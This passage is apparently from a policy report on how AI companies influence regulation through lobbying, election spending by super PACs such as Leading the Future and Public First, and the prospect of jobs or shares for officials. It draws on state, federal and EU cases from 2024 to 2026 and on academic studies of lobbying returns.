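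Researchers have to learn developers' positions from letters, testimony and public statements, which show that developers often disagree. In spring 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill to shield frontier developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill, which would require published safety plans and reports of dangerous incidents. Munis describes both campaigns. Neither counts towards the federal totals.

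### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as an attack with mass casualties. The attorney general could have sued developers that failed to comply. An early version would also have created a state agency for frontier models.

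In a public letter that July, Anthropic set out the changes it wanted before it would support the bill. It asked legislators to drop the new agency and to stop the state from suing over a poor safety plan before any harm had occurred. In August, legislators removed the agency, replaced criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones, and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before a disaster. Wiener said that the amendments addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. Anthropic didn't get everything it asked for, but it wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed the costs. This is unusually good evidence that a company influenced the text of a bill, because the request is public and the bill's author acknowledged it.

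OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle the national security questions raised by frontier models, and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it, and Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress also opposed it. Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, supported it, as did more than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies. Both houses passed it by large majorities, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

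Newsom vetoed the bill, as its opponents wanted, but he didn't adopt OpenAI's main argument. In his veto message, he accepted that California might well need to act alone, especially if Congress did nothing. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models and ignored smaller ones used in risky ways. He may also have had reasons he didn't publish, and he had good cause to worry about an industry that pays a lot of tax in California. Most of the large developers were on the winning side, but that is weaker evidence of influence than Anthropic's letter.

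Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and Wiener rewrote a new bill, SB 53, to follow it. The bill had no shutdown requirement and no general duty to prevent catastrophes. It at first required outside audits, which technology companies had resisted in earlier disputes, but legislators removed that requirement shortly before the final votes.

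In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had joined a European code of practice or a safety agreement with the federal government. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, and Newsom signed it three weeks later. The law's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that amount about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

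SB 53 required little change from Anthropic, which already published a safety framework, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did. The law also stops competitors from dropping a practice that Anthropic intended to keep. Anthropic's endorsement is therefore poor evidence that it would accept burdensome regulation. Its letter about the amended SB 1047 is better evidence, because that bill would have exposed the company to audits and lawsuits.

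### New York's RAISE Act and federal preemption

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology trade groups lobbied against it. Anthropic took no position at first, and its co-founder Jack Clark publicly expressed concern about the bill's effect on smaller companies.

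Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, after its sponsors agreed to bring it close to SB 53. The agreement removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The final version kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and added an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result and called for a national law.

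New York and California converged on the weaker text, which had lost its audit requirement in California. Hochul could defend a common standard, since complying with two different sets of rules costs money and may not make anyone safer. But a company that softens a bill in one large state may benefit again when the next state copies it.

Developers would prefer a single federal law if it replaced state laws and imposed fewer requirements. In its March 2025 letter to the White House, OpenAI proposed relief from state AI laws for companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed regulation by individual states, arguing that a patchwork of laws would make compliance difficult. The campaign group Tech Oversight (2026) alleges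 that Google, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft are also pushing for blanket preemption of state laws.

The first serious attempt to block state AI laws came in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing them. Anthropic's Amodei opposed the ban in the *New York Times*, calling it too blunt, and asked for a federal transparency standard. State officials from both parties also objected. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Issue One (2025) calculated that eight large technology companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of that year. The vote shows that a position with rich supporters can lose badly, although the money covered many other subjects and some of the eight companies may have cared little about the ban.

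Republicans began looking for another way to pass preemption that autumn, as Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported. Congress left it out of the annual defense bill, and the White House then tried to weaken state laws without a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes three steps:

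- An executive order of December 11, 2025 created a Justice Department task force solely to fight state AI laws in court. The order also withholds some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws count as "onerous".
- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict.

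The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state law. Even if EPIC is right, the threat of a lawsuit may be effective. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a law based mainly on notices to the public. EPIC said the new law dropped many important safety and testing requirements. However, Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the original when he signed it in 2024, so Colorado might have weakened it even without the lawsuits.

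Supporters of preemption in Congress began to offer federal requirements for AI developers in exchange for displacing state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft in June 2026 that would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years. The 269-page draft also required audits of the leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

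In July the sponsors turned part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Its requirements depend on a developer's size and include independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In return, states could not impose new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal mainly with risk transparency and incident reporting. But the bill would be stricter than SB 53 in one respect, because it would bring back the audits that California dropped.

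Lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI by September, but McDaniel warned in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) that they might not do it quickly. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

On November 19, Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", under which a federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. This would deny the companies much of what they wanted from a national standard. Democrats will control both chambers from January (Smith 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), which improves the prospects of Trahan's version, although the president could veto it. As of December 2026, no federal statute displaces SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

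### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated AI by its use and had no separate chapter for general-purpose models. European governments and members of the European Parliament then considered placing such models in the high-risk category, which carries heavy duties. OpenAI objected in a 2022 paper for EU officials, arguing that its GPT-3 model was not in itself high-risk. Billy Perrigo published the paper in June 2023 in his *TIME* article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*.

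Parliament's text that month gave developers of general-purpose models a separate, lighter set of duties instead of treating the models as high-risk by default. OpenAI had got what it asked for on this point, but Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments, and the original draft already regulated uses rather than models. Altman had meanwhile been publicly calling for AI regulation. In May 2023 he said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, but he withdrew the remark within days.

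In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct in place of binding rules for AI models themselves. France had a promising developer to protect in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. Both companies had lobbied against strict rules. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral.

Parliament refused, and the compromise of December 2023 kept binding rules. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and respect copyright law. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Open-source models below that threshold are exempt from much of the documentation, which suited Mistral because it released many of its models openly.

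The duties took effect in August 2025, and companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. The US government's mission to the EU had pressed the Commission to abandon the code, so developers that disliked it had US government support, whether or not they had sought it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Meta refused, saying that the code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

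More than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked that July for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. The Commission refused at first, but in November 2025 it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months. It left the frontier developers' duties in place. One likely reason for the difference is that the high-risk rules affect manufacturers, banks and hospitals in every member state, and national governments listen to their complaints. The frontier developers' duties affect only the handful of companies, most of them American, that train the largest models.

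### Does lobbying change outcomes?

*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Nvidia increased its lobbying budget from $640,000 to $4.9 million and that Huang met President Trump several times during 2025. It also reports that Trump relaxed the limits on selling Nvidia's chips to China in July and December of that year. Trump might have made the same decisions if Nvidia had spent nothing on lobbying. He was also negotiating over trade with China, some of his advisers wanted Chinese companies to depend on American chips, and the government arranged to take a share of the revenue.

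The timing of lobbying is also a poor guide to its effect, because companies lobby hardest when they expect a decision. Spending would therefore rise around decisions even if it had no effect on them. Anthropic's lobbying reached a record in the second quarter of 2026, when the government forced it to withdraw its two best models. That timing is poor evidence that the lobbying caused the withdrawal, and a favourable decision after a record quarter would be equally poor evidence that lobbying works. A proper test has to estimate what officials would have done without the lobbying.

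The most famous estimate of the return on lobbying comes from *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (2009), by Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz. The paper examines a tax holiday that Congress granted in 2004, which let multinational companies bring foreign profits home for one year at a tax rate of 5.25% rather than 35%. The researchers compared lobbying records with the companies' tax disclosures and found that 93 companies that lobbied for the holiday spent about $283 million and saved $62.5 billion, or about $220 for every dollar spent.

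That ratio counts the entire tax break as a return on lobbying. Companies that hadn't lobbied could use the holiday too, and many that had lobbied could have avoided the 35% rate by leaving their profits abroad. The study also examined a campaign that succeeded, so it doesn't measure how much other companies lost on failed ones. If the lobbying raised the chance of the tax holiday by one percentage point, the expected return was $2.20 per dollar rather than $220. An increase of just under half a point would still have covered the cost of the lobbying.

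Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) covers energy policies before Congress in 2007 and 2008, including proposals that failed. Kang estimated that lobbying had a very small effect on the probability that a policy would become law, yet the average return was still above 130%. The d × L calculation predicts this result when a lot of money depends on a decision. However, the estimate relies on a model of how companies choose their spending, and energy companies had decades of experience in Washington.

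*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, estimates how much lobbyists' revenue depends on their connections to serving politicians. It follows lobbyists who had once worked for a member of Congress and compares their revenue before and after that politician left office. Those who had worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue on average, or about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it also occurred when the senator left unexpectedly.

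Lobbyists who once worked for a senator keep their expertise when the senator leaves office, so the revenue they lose at that point is a good measure of what clients pay for the connection. The loss is evidence that companies hire former congressional staff for more than what they know. It doesn't show that the connection ever changed a law, and clients may overestimate its value.

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, examines whether the richer side usually wins. The researchers asked a random sample of lobbyists which issue each had worked on most recently, then followed the resulting 98 issues from 1999 to 2002. On roughly 60% of them, policy hadn't changed after four years. The side that spent more on lobbying won 52% of the time, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won 50%. The side with more high-level allies in government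 won 78% of the time.

Money can still matter despite these results, because rich companies often oppose each other, which hides the effect of what each spends, and existing policy may already favour whoever had money in the past. For AI, the difficulty of changing existing policy helps opponents of a new federal restriction, who only need Congress to do nothing, but hurts supporters of preemption, who need a new law to displace SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

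The figure for allies is hard to interpret, since officials may join a side because they expect it to win. It does fit the preemption dispute, in which the Senate rejected the companies' request by 99 votes to 1, but the companies then got much further with a president who already agreed with them.

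## Election spending as reward and threat

Elections decide which officials a company will have to persuade. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $5.75 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. AI super PACs spent $79 million on House and Senate races in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026).

A super PAC may not give money to a candidate or plan its advertising with a campaign, but it can buy advertisements for or against anyone. The advertisements are meant to change who wins, but they can also influence legislators whom the super PAC never contacts, because those legislators see that a vote might lead to spending against them.

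### Why an attack on one legislator affects others

Suppose a legislator is deciding whether to sponsor a strict AI bill. She cares about it enough to accept a drop of 3 percentage points in her chance of reelection. She thinks there is a 2% chance that a super PAC will attack her over the bill, and that an attack would lower her chance of reelection by 10 points. The expected drop is 2% of 10 points, or 0.2 points, so she sponsors the bill.

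Now suppose a super PAC has already spent $8 million against a colleague who sponsored a similar bill. She raises her estimate of being the next target from 2% to 40%, which brings her expected loss to 4 points, and she drops the bill. The super PAC has spent nothing in her district. If 20 legislators reason the same way, it has spent $400,000 for each of them.

This kind of threat works best on legislators who act alone. A group that can afford four such attacks can't punish all 40 sponsors of a bill. Each of the 40 has a 10% chance of being attacked and an expected loss of 1 point, whereas if there are only four sponsors, each can expect an attack and a loss of 10 points. The legislator in the example would therefore join a bill with 14 or more sponsors but not one with five.

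A rival group can reduce this threat by spending money to defend anyone who comes under attack. If its help cuts the damage from 10 points to 2, her expected loss falls to 0.8 points and she sponsors the bill after all. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, describes the two main AI networks in roughly these terms, with one warning politicians against regulating AI without the industry's input and the other promising to support those who do.

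Most of the more than 175 AI-funded advertisements that the Tech Oversight Project had catalogued by August did not discuss AI, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026). One in Texas promoted the congressional candidate Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology investment to "defeat China", but did not get any closer to the subject of AI, the Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Voters who saw it learned nothing about AI regulation, but other politicians could still find out which group had paid for it and what that group wanted.

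### The two networks

Leading the Future and Public First each consist of a lead super PAC, one affiliate for Democrats, one for Republicans, and a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Leading the Future copied this design from the crypto industry's Fairshake network and shares a strategist with it, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a spending tracker by the technology writer Molly White. Public First's election spending figures come from Citation Needed's *Public First* and run only to October.

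| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | August 2025 | November 2025 |
| State AI laws | Wants a single federal framework in their place | Supports them unless Congress passes a comprehensive law |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $12.5 million each | Anthropic, $40 million, which may not go to elections; Anthropic employees, $3.2 million |
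| Total it says it has raised | More than $140 million by April 2026 | $80 million by June 2026 |
| Election spending | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |

Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman gave $75 million of the $80.8 million in donations that Leading the Future's super PACs have disclosed. Andreessen and Horowitz founded Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. Greg Brockman, Anna's husband, is OpenAI's president. OpenAI itself does not appear among the donors.

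Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports the larger total of $140 million, which comes from the network itself. Unpaid pledges and gifts to its nonprofit, Build American AI, could account for the difference. The announced figure may matter more as a deterrent than the disclosed one, since a legislator has to guess how much the group could spend against her.

Public First also benefited from appearing to have a large election budget. When Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, in February 2026, most news outlets assumed that the money would pay for election ads. In April, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had forbidden this. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected the reports, and Transformer argued that the misunderstanding made Public First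 look like a credible match for its rival. Anthropic (2026) stated the condition openly when it gave another $20 million in July.

Even with this condition, Anthropic's money can help the group spend more on elections. Tax rules generally require a nonprofit of this kind to spend less than half its budget on electing or defeating candidates. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, the rules would let it spend nearly $40 million from other donors on elections. Nobody outside the organization knows who most of those donors are.

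The networks are rivals, but their policies overlap. Both accept some rules for AI and want to protect children online, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Leading the Future says it does not oppose all state laws, and it supports the final version of New York's RAISE Act. Brad Carson, who leads Public First Action, accepts that a comprehensive federal law could displace state ones. The networks disagree mainly about what Congress should require of developers before it overrides state laws.

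### Meta's money in the states

Meta runs its own super PACs and aims them mostly at state legislatures. Jenkins reported that it has prepared to spend $65 million on state candidates. The Reform Compass' *Paying for Power* traced the money to at least four committees, several of which Meta never announced. Two of them work in Texas and Illinois. Meta and Google also set up California Leads, a $10 million super PAC for legislative candidates in California.

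State legislatures passed SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and a sum too small to matter much in a US Senate race can dominate a campaign for a statehouse seat. But not all of this money concerns frontier models, because states also regulate social media, privacy and data centers. Meta could survive a ban on frontier AI more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic, yet it plans to spend more on elections than either of the two networks had spent. A company's dependence on frontier models therefore doesn't reliably predict how much it will spend on elections.

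### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act. In November 2025, when he was running for an open seat in Congress, Leading the Future promised to stop him. The Manhattan district is safely Democratic, so the primary on June 23, 2026 would in effect choose the new member.

Leading the Future supported the weakened act that became law in December but still spent about $8 million against Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stricter version, CNBC reported. New York had already passed the law, but the spending could still keep Bores out of Congress and warn other legislators. Leading the Future had said that it would "aggressively oppose policymakers and candidates in states across the country" who obstructed American leadership in AI, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*.

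*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million for and against Bores, or 42% of their primary spending. Leading the Future's Democratic affiliate, Think Big, paid for the attacks, and Public First's affiliate, Jobs and Democracy PAC, spent about $13 million defending him. Other groups brought the total in his favor to about $19 million. One of them, Guardrails Alliance, has support from current and former OpenAI employees.

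Public First spent most of its money late. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), a tracker based on campaign filings, shows that by June 5 Think Big had spent $6.3 million against Bores, while Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent $3.5 million for him. Spending for Bores overtook spending against him in the final week. A legislator watching in early June would have seen a sponsor of an AI safety bill under heavy attack, with much less money spent to defend him.

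Bores came a close second in a field of five. The winner, Micah Lasher, took 39% of the vote and announced on election night that he wouldn't take his cues from either AI company. Three explanations of the result circulated:

- The attack worked. Leading the Future set out to beat Bores, and he lost. Kovacevich dismissed the other side's claims of success with the remark "You only need to spin when you don't succeed."
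- The attack helped Bores, though not enough. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning.
- The AI money did not decide the race. Lasher was the favorite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him.

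The first explanation assumes that Bores would have won without the attack, and nobody has produced evidence of that. Calvin's account is plausible, but little-known candidates often rise in the polls as voters begin to pay attention, and $19 million of friendly advertising would help any candidate. We can't separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the defense in this race, because Bores probably wouldn't have had one without the other.

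The industry gained little in policy terms. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supports a moratorium on new data centers. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores.

The effect on other legislators matters more than who won the seat. Carson called Bores's loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it had shown that supporters of AI safety could raise money too. A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that the network was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way. This fits Citation Needed's records, in which Bores is the only candidate that Leading the Future's super PACs spent money to oppose during the election cycle. Public First also spent money opposing candidates, but less than $1 million.

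For the legislator in the example, an attack is less likely than the threats of 2025 suggested and may do less damage. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, campaigned against AI super PAC money, and won his race for the state Senate on the day Bores lost. Members of Congress also introduced new AI bills that summer, including the FRONTIER Act.

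Deterrence is still hard to rule out, because a legislator who decides not to write a bill leaves no record. Leading the Future may have stopped attacking because its first attack failed, or because that attack had already deterred other legislators.

### Why win rates mislead

CNBC found that by early July, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to run. Every candidate that Public First supported had won except Bores. Both networks often choose candidates who are likely to win anyway, so these records are weak evidence that their spending worked. If each of Leading the Future's 26 candidates who had already run started with a 95% chance of winning, about 25 would have won even if its advertisements had no effect.

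Many of the candidates were incumbents, who rarely lose primaries, and others had President Trump's endorsement. Two early choices, Aaron Flint in Montana and Chris McGowan in Iowa, were running in reliably Republican districts with Trump's support, according to Fox News. The two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, sometimes back the same person. Both spent money on Kevin Hern, a strong favorite in Oklahoma's Republican Senate primary. Both supported Byron Donalds, the front-runner for governor of Florida, and Public First's advertisements praised his apparent opposition to overriding state AI laws. Leading the Future wants those laws overridden, so at least one network was probably spending to gain a future governor's goodwill rather than to support his current views.

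Close races are more informative, but there are few of them. In North Carolina, Representative Valerie Foushee led her primary by little more than 1,000 votes after Public First spent $1.6 million in her favor, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). With a margin that small, the money could easily have made the difference. In Illinois, Leading the Future spent $1.4 million on Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. Fortune (2026) reported that AI and crypto groups had "spent big and lost often" in that state's primaries.

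Supporting a candidate who is sure to win can still be useful. A member of Congress who didn't need the help may remember who offered it, and other candidates may hope for the same support. In The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), Sledge suggested that the aim may be to win a few allies, because a handful of members can sometimes block a bill even though they are too few to pass one.

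It is hard to prove that such help changes anything. Leading the Future's Republican affiliate spent $260,000 on Jay Obernolte in May 2026, and in June he published his draft preemption bill. The network more likely rewarded a position he already held, though the timing looks suspicious, because he must have been working on such a long draft well before May.

### The general election

After the New York primary, both networks became more cautious. The Intercept reported that by late October they had spent $50.7 million on primaries and $8.5 million on the general election. Sledge calculated that 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Most of Leading the Future's general election money went to safe seats.

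The exception was South Carolina, where two of Leading the Future's super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. That is more than 5% of the networks' combined spending, so either Sledge's sources did not consider the race contested or some of the money came in the last days. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

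Stan, citing a tally by Fortune, reported that most of the Republicans either network supported in the closest races also lost. This record is as misleading as the good one in the primaries, because a Republican in a close race was likely to lose that year whoever paid for the advertisements. Democrats won at least seven Senate seats from Republicans that night, including one in Kansas, as Friedman (2026) noted in *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*. The results do show that a few million dollars could not overcome a national swing.

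Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank. In October, before the results came in, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### What experiments and share prices show

In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether donations help people get meetings. An advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The researchers chose at random which offices were told this and which were told only that the visitors were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the visitors were donors.

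Because the researchers assigned the wording at random, the difference is good evidence that donor status itself increased access, but not that the meetings changed any votes. The heads of frontier AI companies can get meetings without donating, so donations probably buy more access for smaller companies and for groups with less famous leaders.

*Quid Pro Quo?* (2020), by Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch, tested whether companies gain financially from campaign donations. It compared companies that gave to the winners of very close elections with companies that gave to the losers. Luck largely decides such elections, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. If donations bought valuable favors, the first group's share prices should rise compared with the second's. The researchers found no such gain on average.

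That result fits the weak effects of donations on votes that Ansolabehere and colleagues found, but it is weak evidence about super PACs. A company's political committee can give a candidate only a few thousand dollars per election, while Leading the Future spent $8 million on one primary. The method would also miss a successful threat. If both candidates in a race fear the same super PAC, the company funding it benefits whoever wins, so comparing winners with losers shows no difference.

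A threat also depends on whether advertising can defeat someone. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments, mostly on mail, phone calls and canvassing. Its best estimate of the average effect on voters' choice of candidate in a general election was zero. The effects were larger in primaries, where voters can't rely on the party label because all the candidates belong to one party. The AI networks therefore had good reason to concentrate on primaries, and a legislator in a safe seat has more to fear from an attack in a primary than in the general election.

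### How the money can backfire

Leading the Future started with the advantage that few voters cared much about AI. A March 2026 NBC News poll found that 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. But Rogelberg reported that the research firm Blue Rose ranked AI only 29th of 39 issues by importance, although it had risen faster than any other. When voters care little about an unpopular industry, it can spend safely on elections as long as nobody makes its spending an issue.

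Democratic campaigns have made holding technology companies to account an election issue. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for federal office or governor in which campaigns ran advertisements on the subject. It found only two such advertisements in the elections from 2020 to 2024. One of the new advertisements attacked Laurie Buckhout, a North Carolina Republican, for having the support of an AI super PAC. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies and has an interest in presenting the message as a success, but campaigns normally test a message on voters before paying to broadcast it.

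An attack that voters recognize as funded by AI companies may raise the target's chance of winning. Such spending also attracts money to the other side. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that Public First's organizers credited their fund-raising to the backlash against pro-industry spending.

Voters' hostility may not extend to frontier models, though. Much of it was about data centers, which people associate with higher electricity bills and heavy water use. Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. Someone who votes against a data center may have no opinion on whether AI developers should submit to outside audits. A legislator could satisfy those voters by opposing data centers and still give the companies the federal standard they want. The first test will come after January, when those who can vote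 on preemption will include Andrews, whom Leading the Future spent $4.8 million trying to keep out of the Senate.

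## Jobs and shares for individual officials

A job or a block of shares makes an official richer, so it can influence unelected officials as well as legislators, whom election money helps stay in office. The Commerce Department officials who ordered Anthropic to withdraw its models in June 2026, for example, were unelected. An official usually has to wait for a job, and so has to judge what the prospect is worth now and whether the job will ever be offered.

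### When a later reward can change a decision

Suppose an official could soften a restriction and hopes that a developer will later hire her. Let B be the extra money she would earn in that job, t the number of years until it starts, and r the rate at which she discounts future money. Let p be the amount by which softening the rule raises her chance of getting the job. Complying costs her C, in damage to her conscience or her standing with colleagues, and she runs a risk q of a penalty F. The reward can tempt her only if

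p × B / (1 + r)^t > C + q × F

Suppose the job starts in three years and would bring her an extra $2 million. If she discounts at 10% a year, it is worth about $1.5 million today. If softening the rule raises her chance of getting the job by 50 percentage points, that increase is worth $750,000 to her. With a C of $300,000 and a 10% risk of a $3 million penalty, her costs come to $600,000, so the reward is tempting. If her chance rises by only 30 points, the increase is worth $450,000, which is less than her costs, and she has no reason to soften the rule.

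If she acts only on an unspoken hope, prosecutors have no bargain to prove, so q is close to zero. Her costs then fall to $300,000, and even the 30-point improvement is enough.

The formula also shows when the revolving door is harmless. An official gains nothing by complying if the developer would hire her anyway, because p is then zero. If developers prefer to hire officials with a record of strict enforcement, p is negative and the hope of a job makes her stricter.

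### Why private promises are hard to believe

A developer could try to raise p by promising her the job. But she has reason to doubt the promise, because once she has softened the rule, keeping the promise would cost the developer money and gain it nothing. This is called a commitment problem. She couldn't sue if the developer broke the promise, because courts don't enforce contracts to buy official acts. Paying her in advance reverses the problem, since she could keep the money and still enforce the rule.

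Such promises therefore depend on reputation. Suppose keeping this one costs the developer $2 million, and a reputation for reliability among officials is worth $500,000 a year to it. If that benefit lasts indefinitely, it is worth $5 million today at a 10% discount rate, so the developer gains by keeping its word. If the developer expects to need officials for only three more years, the benefit is worth about $1.2 million, which is less than the cost of keeping the promise. Jobs are well suited to building this reputation because colleagues still in government can see who got one, as De Chiara and Schwarz noted.

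Companies that depend on staying at the frontier of AI may struggle to make credible long-term promises, because one that fails during a pause can't reward anybody. A promise to share the enormous wealth that advanced AI might create is also doubtful, because a company that rich and powerful may no longer care what officials think of it.

### How shares replace a promise

Shares avoid the commitment problem. If an official already owns $500,000 of a developer's shares, and lifting a restriction would raise the price by 8%, she gains $40,000 by lifting it, even if she and the company have never spoken. The company can't withhold the gain from her, because every shareholder gets the same 8%. It also doesn't have to ask her for anything, because she benefits from any decision that helps the company, including ones its lobbyists haven't thought of.

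A small shareholding gives an official only a small incentive to favor a company. If the share price rose 8%, an official with $5,000 of shares would gain $400. An official who owns AI companies through a broad index fund has little reason to favor any one of them. Officials can also sell their shares, which ends the incentive.

A company can add a gift by selling shares to an official for less than they are worth. If she pays $250,000 for shares worth $500,000, she is immediately $250,000 richer and still gains from later decisions that raise their value. A private company can hide the discount more easily than a listed one because its shares have no public price. Anthropic's shares had none until November 2026, and OpenAI's still have none.

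### How a company could bribe a committee cheaply

Legislatures and many agencies decide by vote. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) showed that a group that decides this way can cost less to corrupt than a single official.

Suppose five committee members vote on weakening a rule, and three votes are enough. Each member loses 10 if the rule becomes weaker. A company offers every member 11 for a vote in favor that decides the outcome, and 1 for a vote in favor that doesn't. The table gives one member's payoffs.

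| Other members voting in favor | Payoff from voting in favor | Payoff from voting against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −10 + 11 = 1 | 0 |
| 3 or 4 | −10 + 1 = −9 | −10 |

Voting in favor is better by 1 in every row, so all five members do it. The proposal passes by 5 votes to 0, no single vote is decisive, and the company pays 5 in total. The members lose 50 between them. A single official who disliked the change as much would have demanded more than 10. The company would gain even if the weaker rule were worth only 6 to it. In Dal Bó's example the small payment is a penny, so the company pays almost nothing. He offers this as one explanation for Tullock's puzzle of why political favors are so cheap.

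The result depends on strong assumptions, which Dal Bó relaxes in a 2004 version of the paper:

- The company can make each payment depend on how everyone voted. If it can pay only for a member's own vote, or only for the result because the ballot is secret, it has to compensate three members in full, at a cost of slightly more than 30.
- Members care about the result but not about how they themselves vote. If constituents punish each vote in favor by 4, whatever the result, the company has to cover that for all five members and the price rises to just over 20.
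- Members can't make binding agreements with each other. A political party that fined anyone who voted in favor could raise the price much further.

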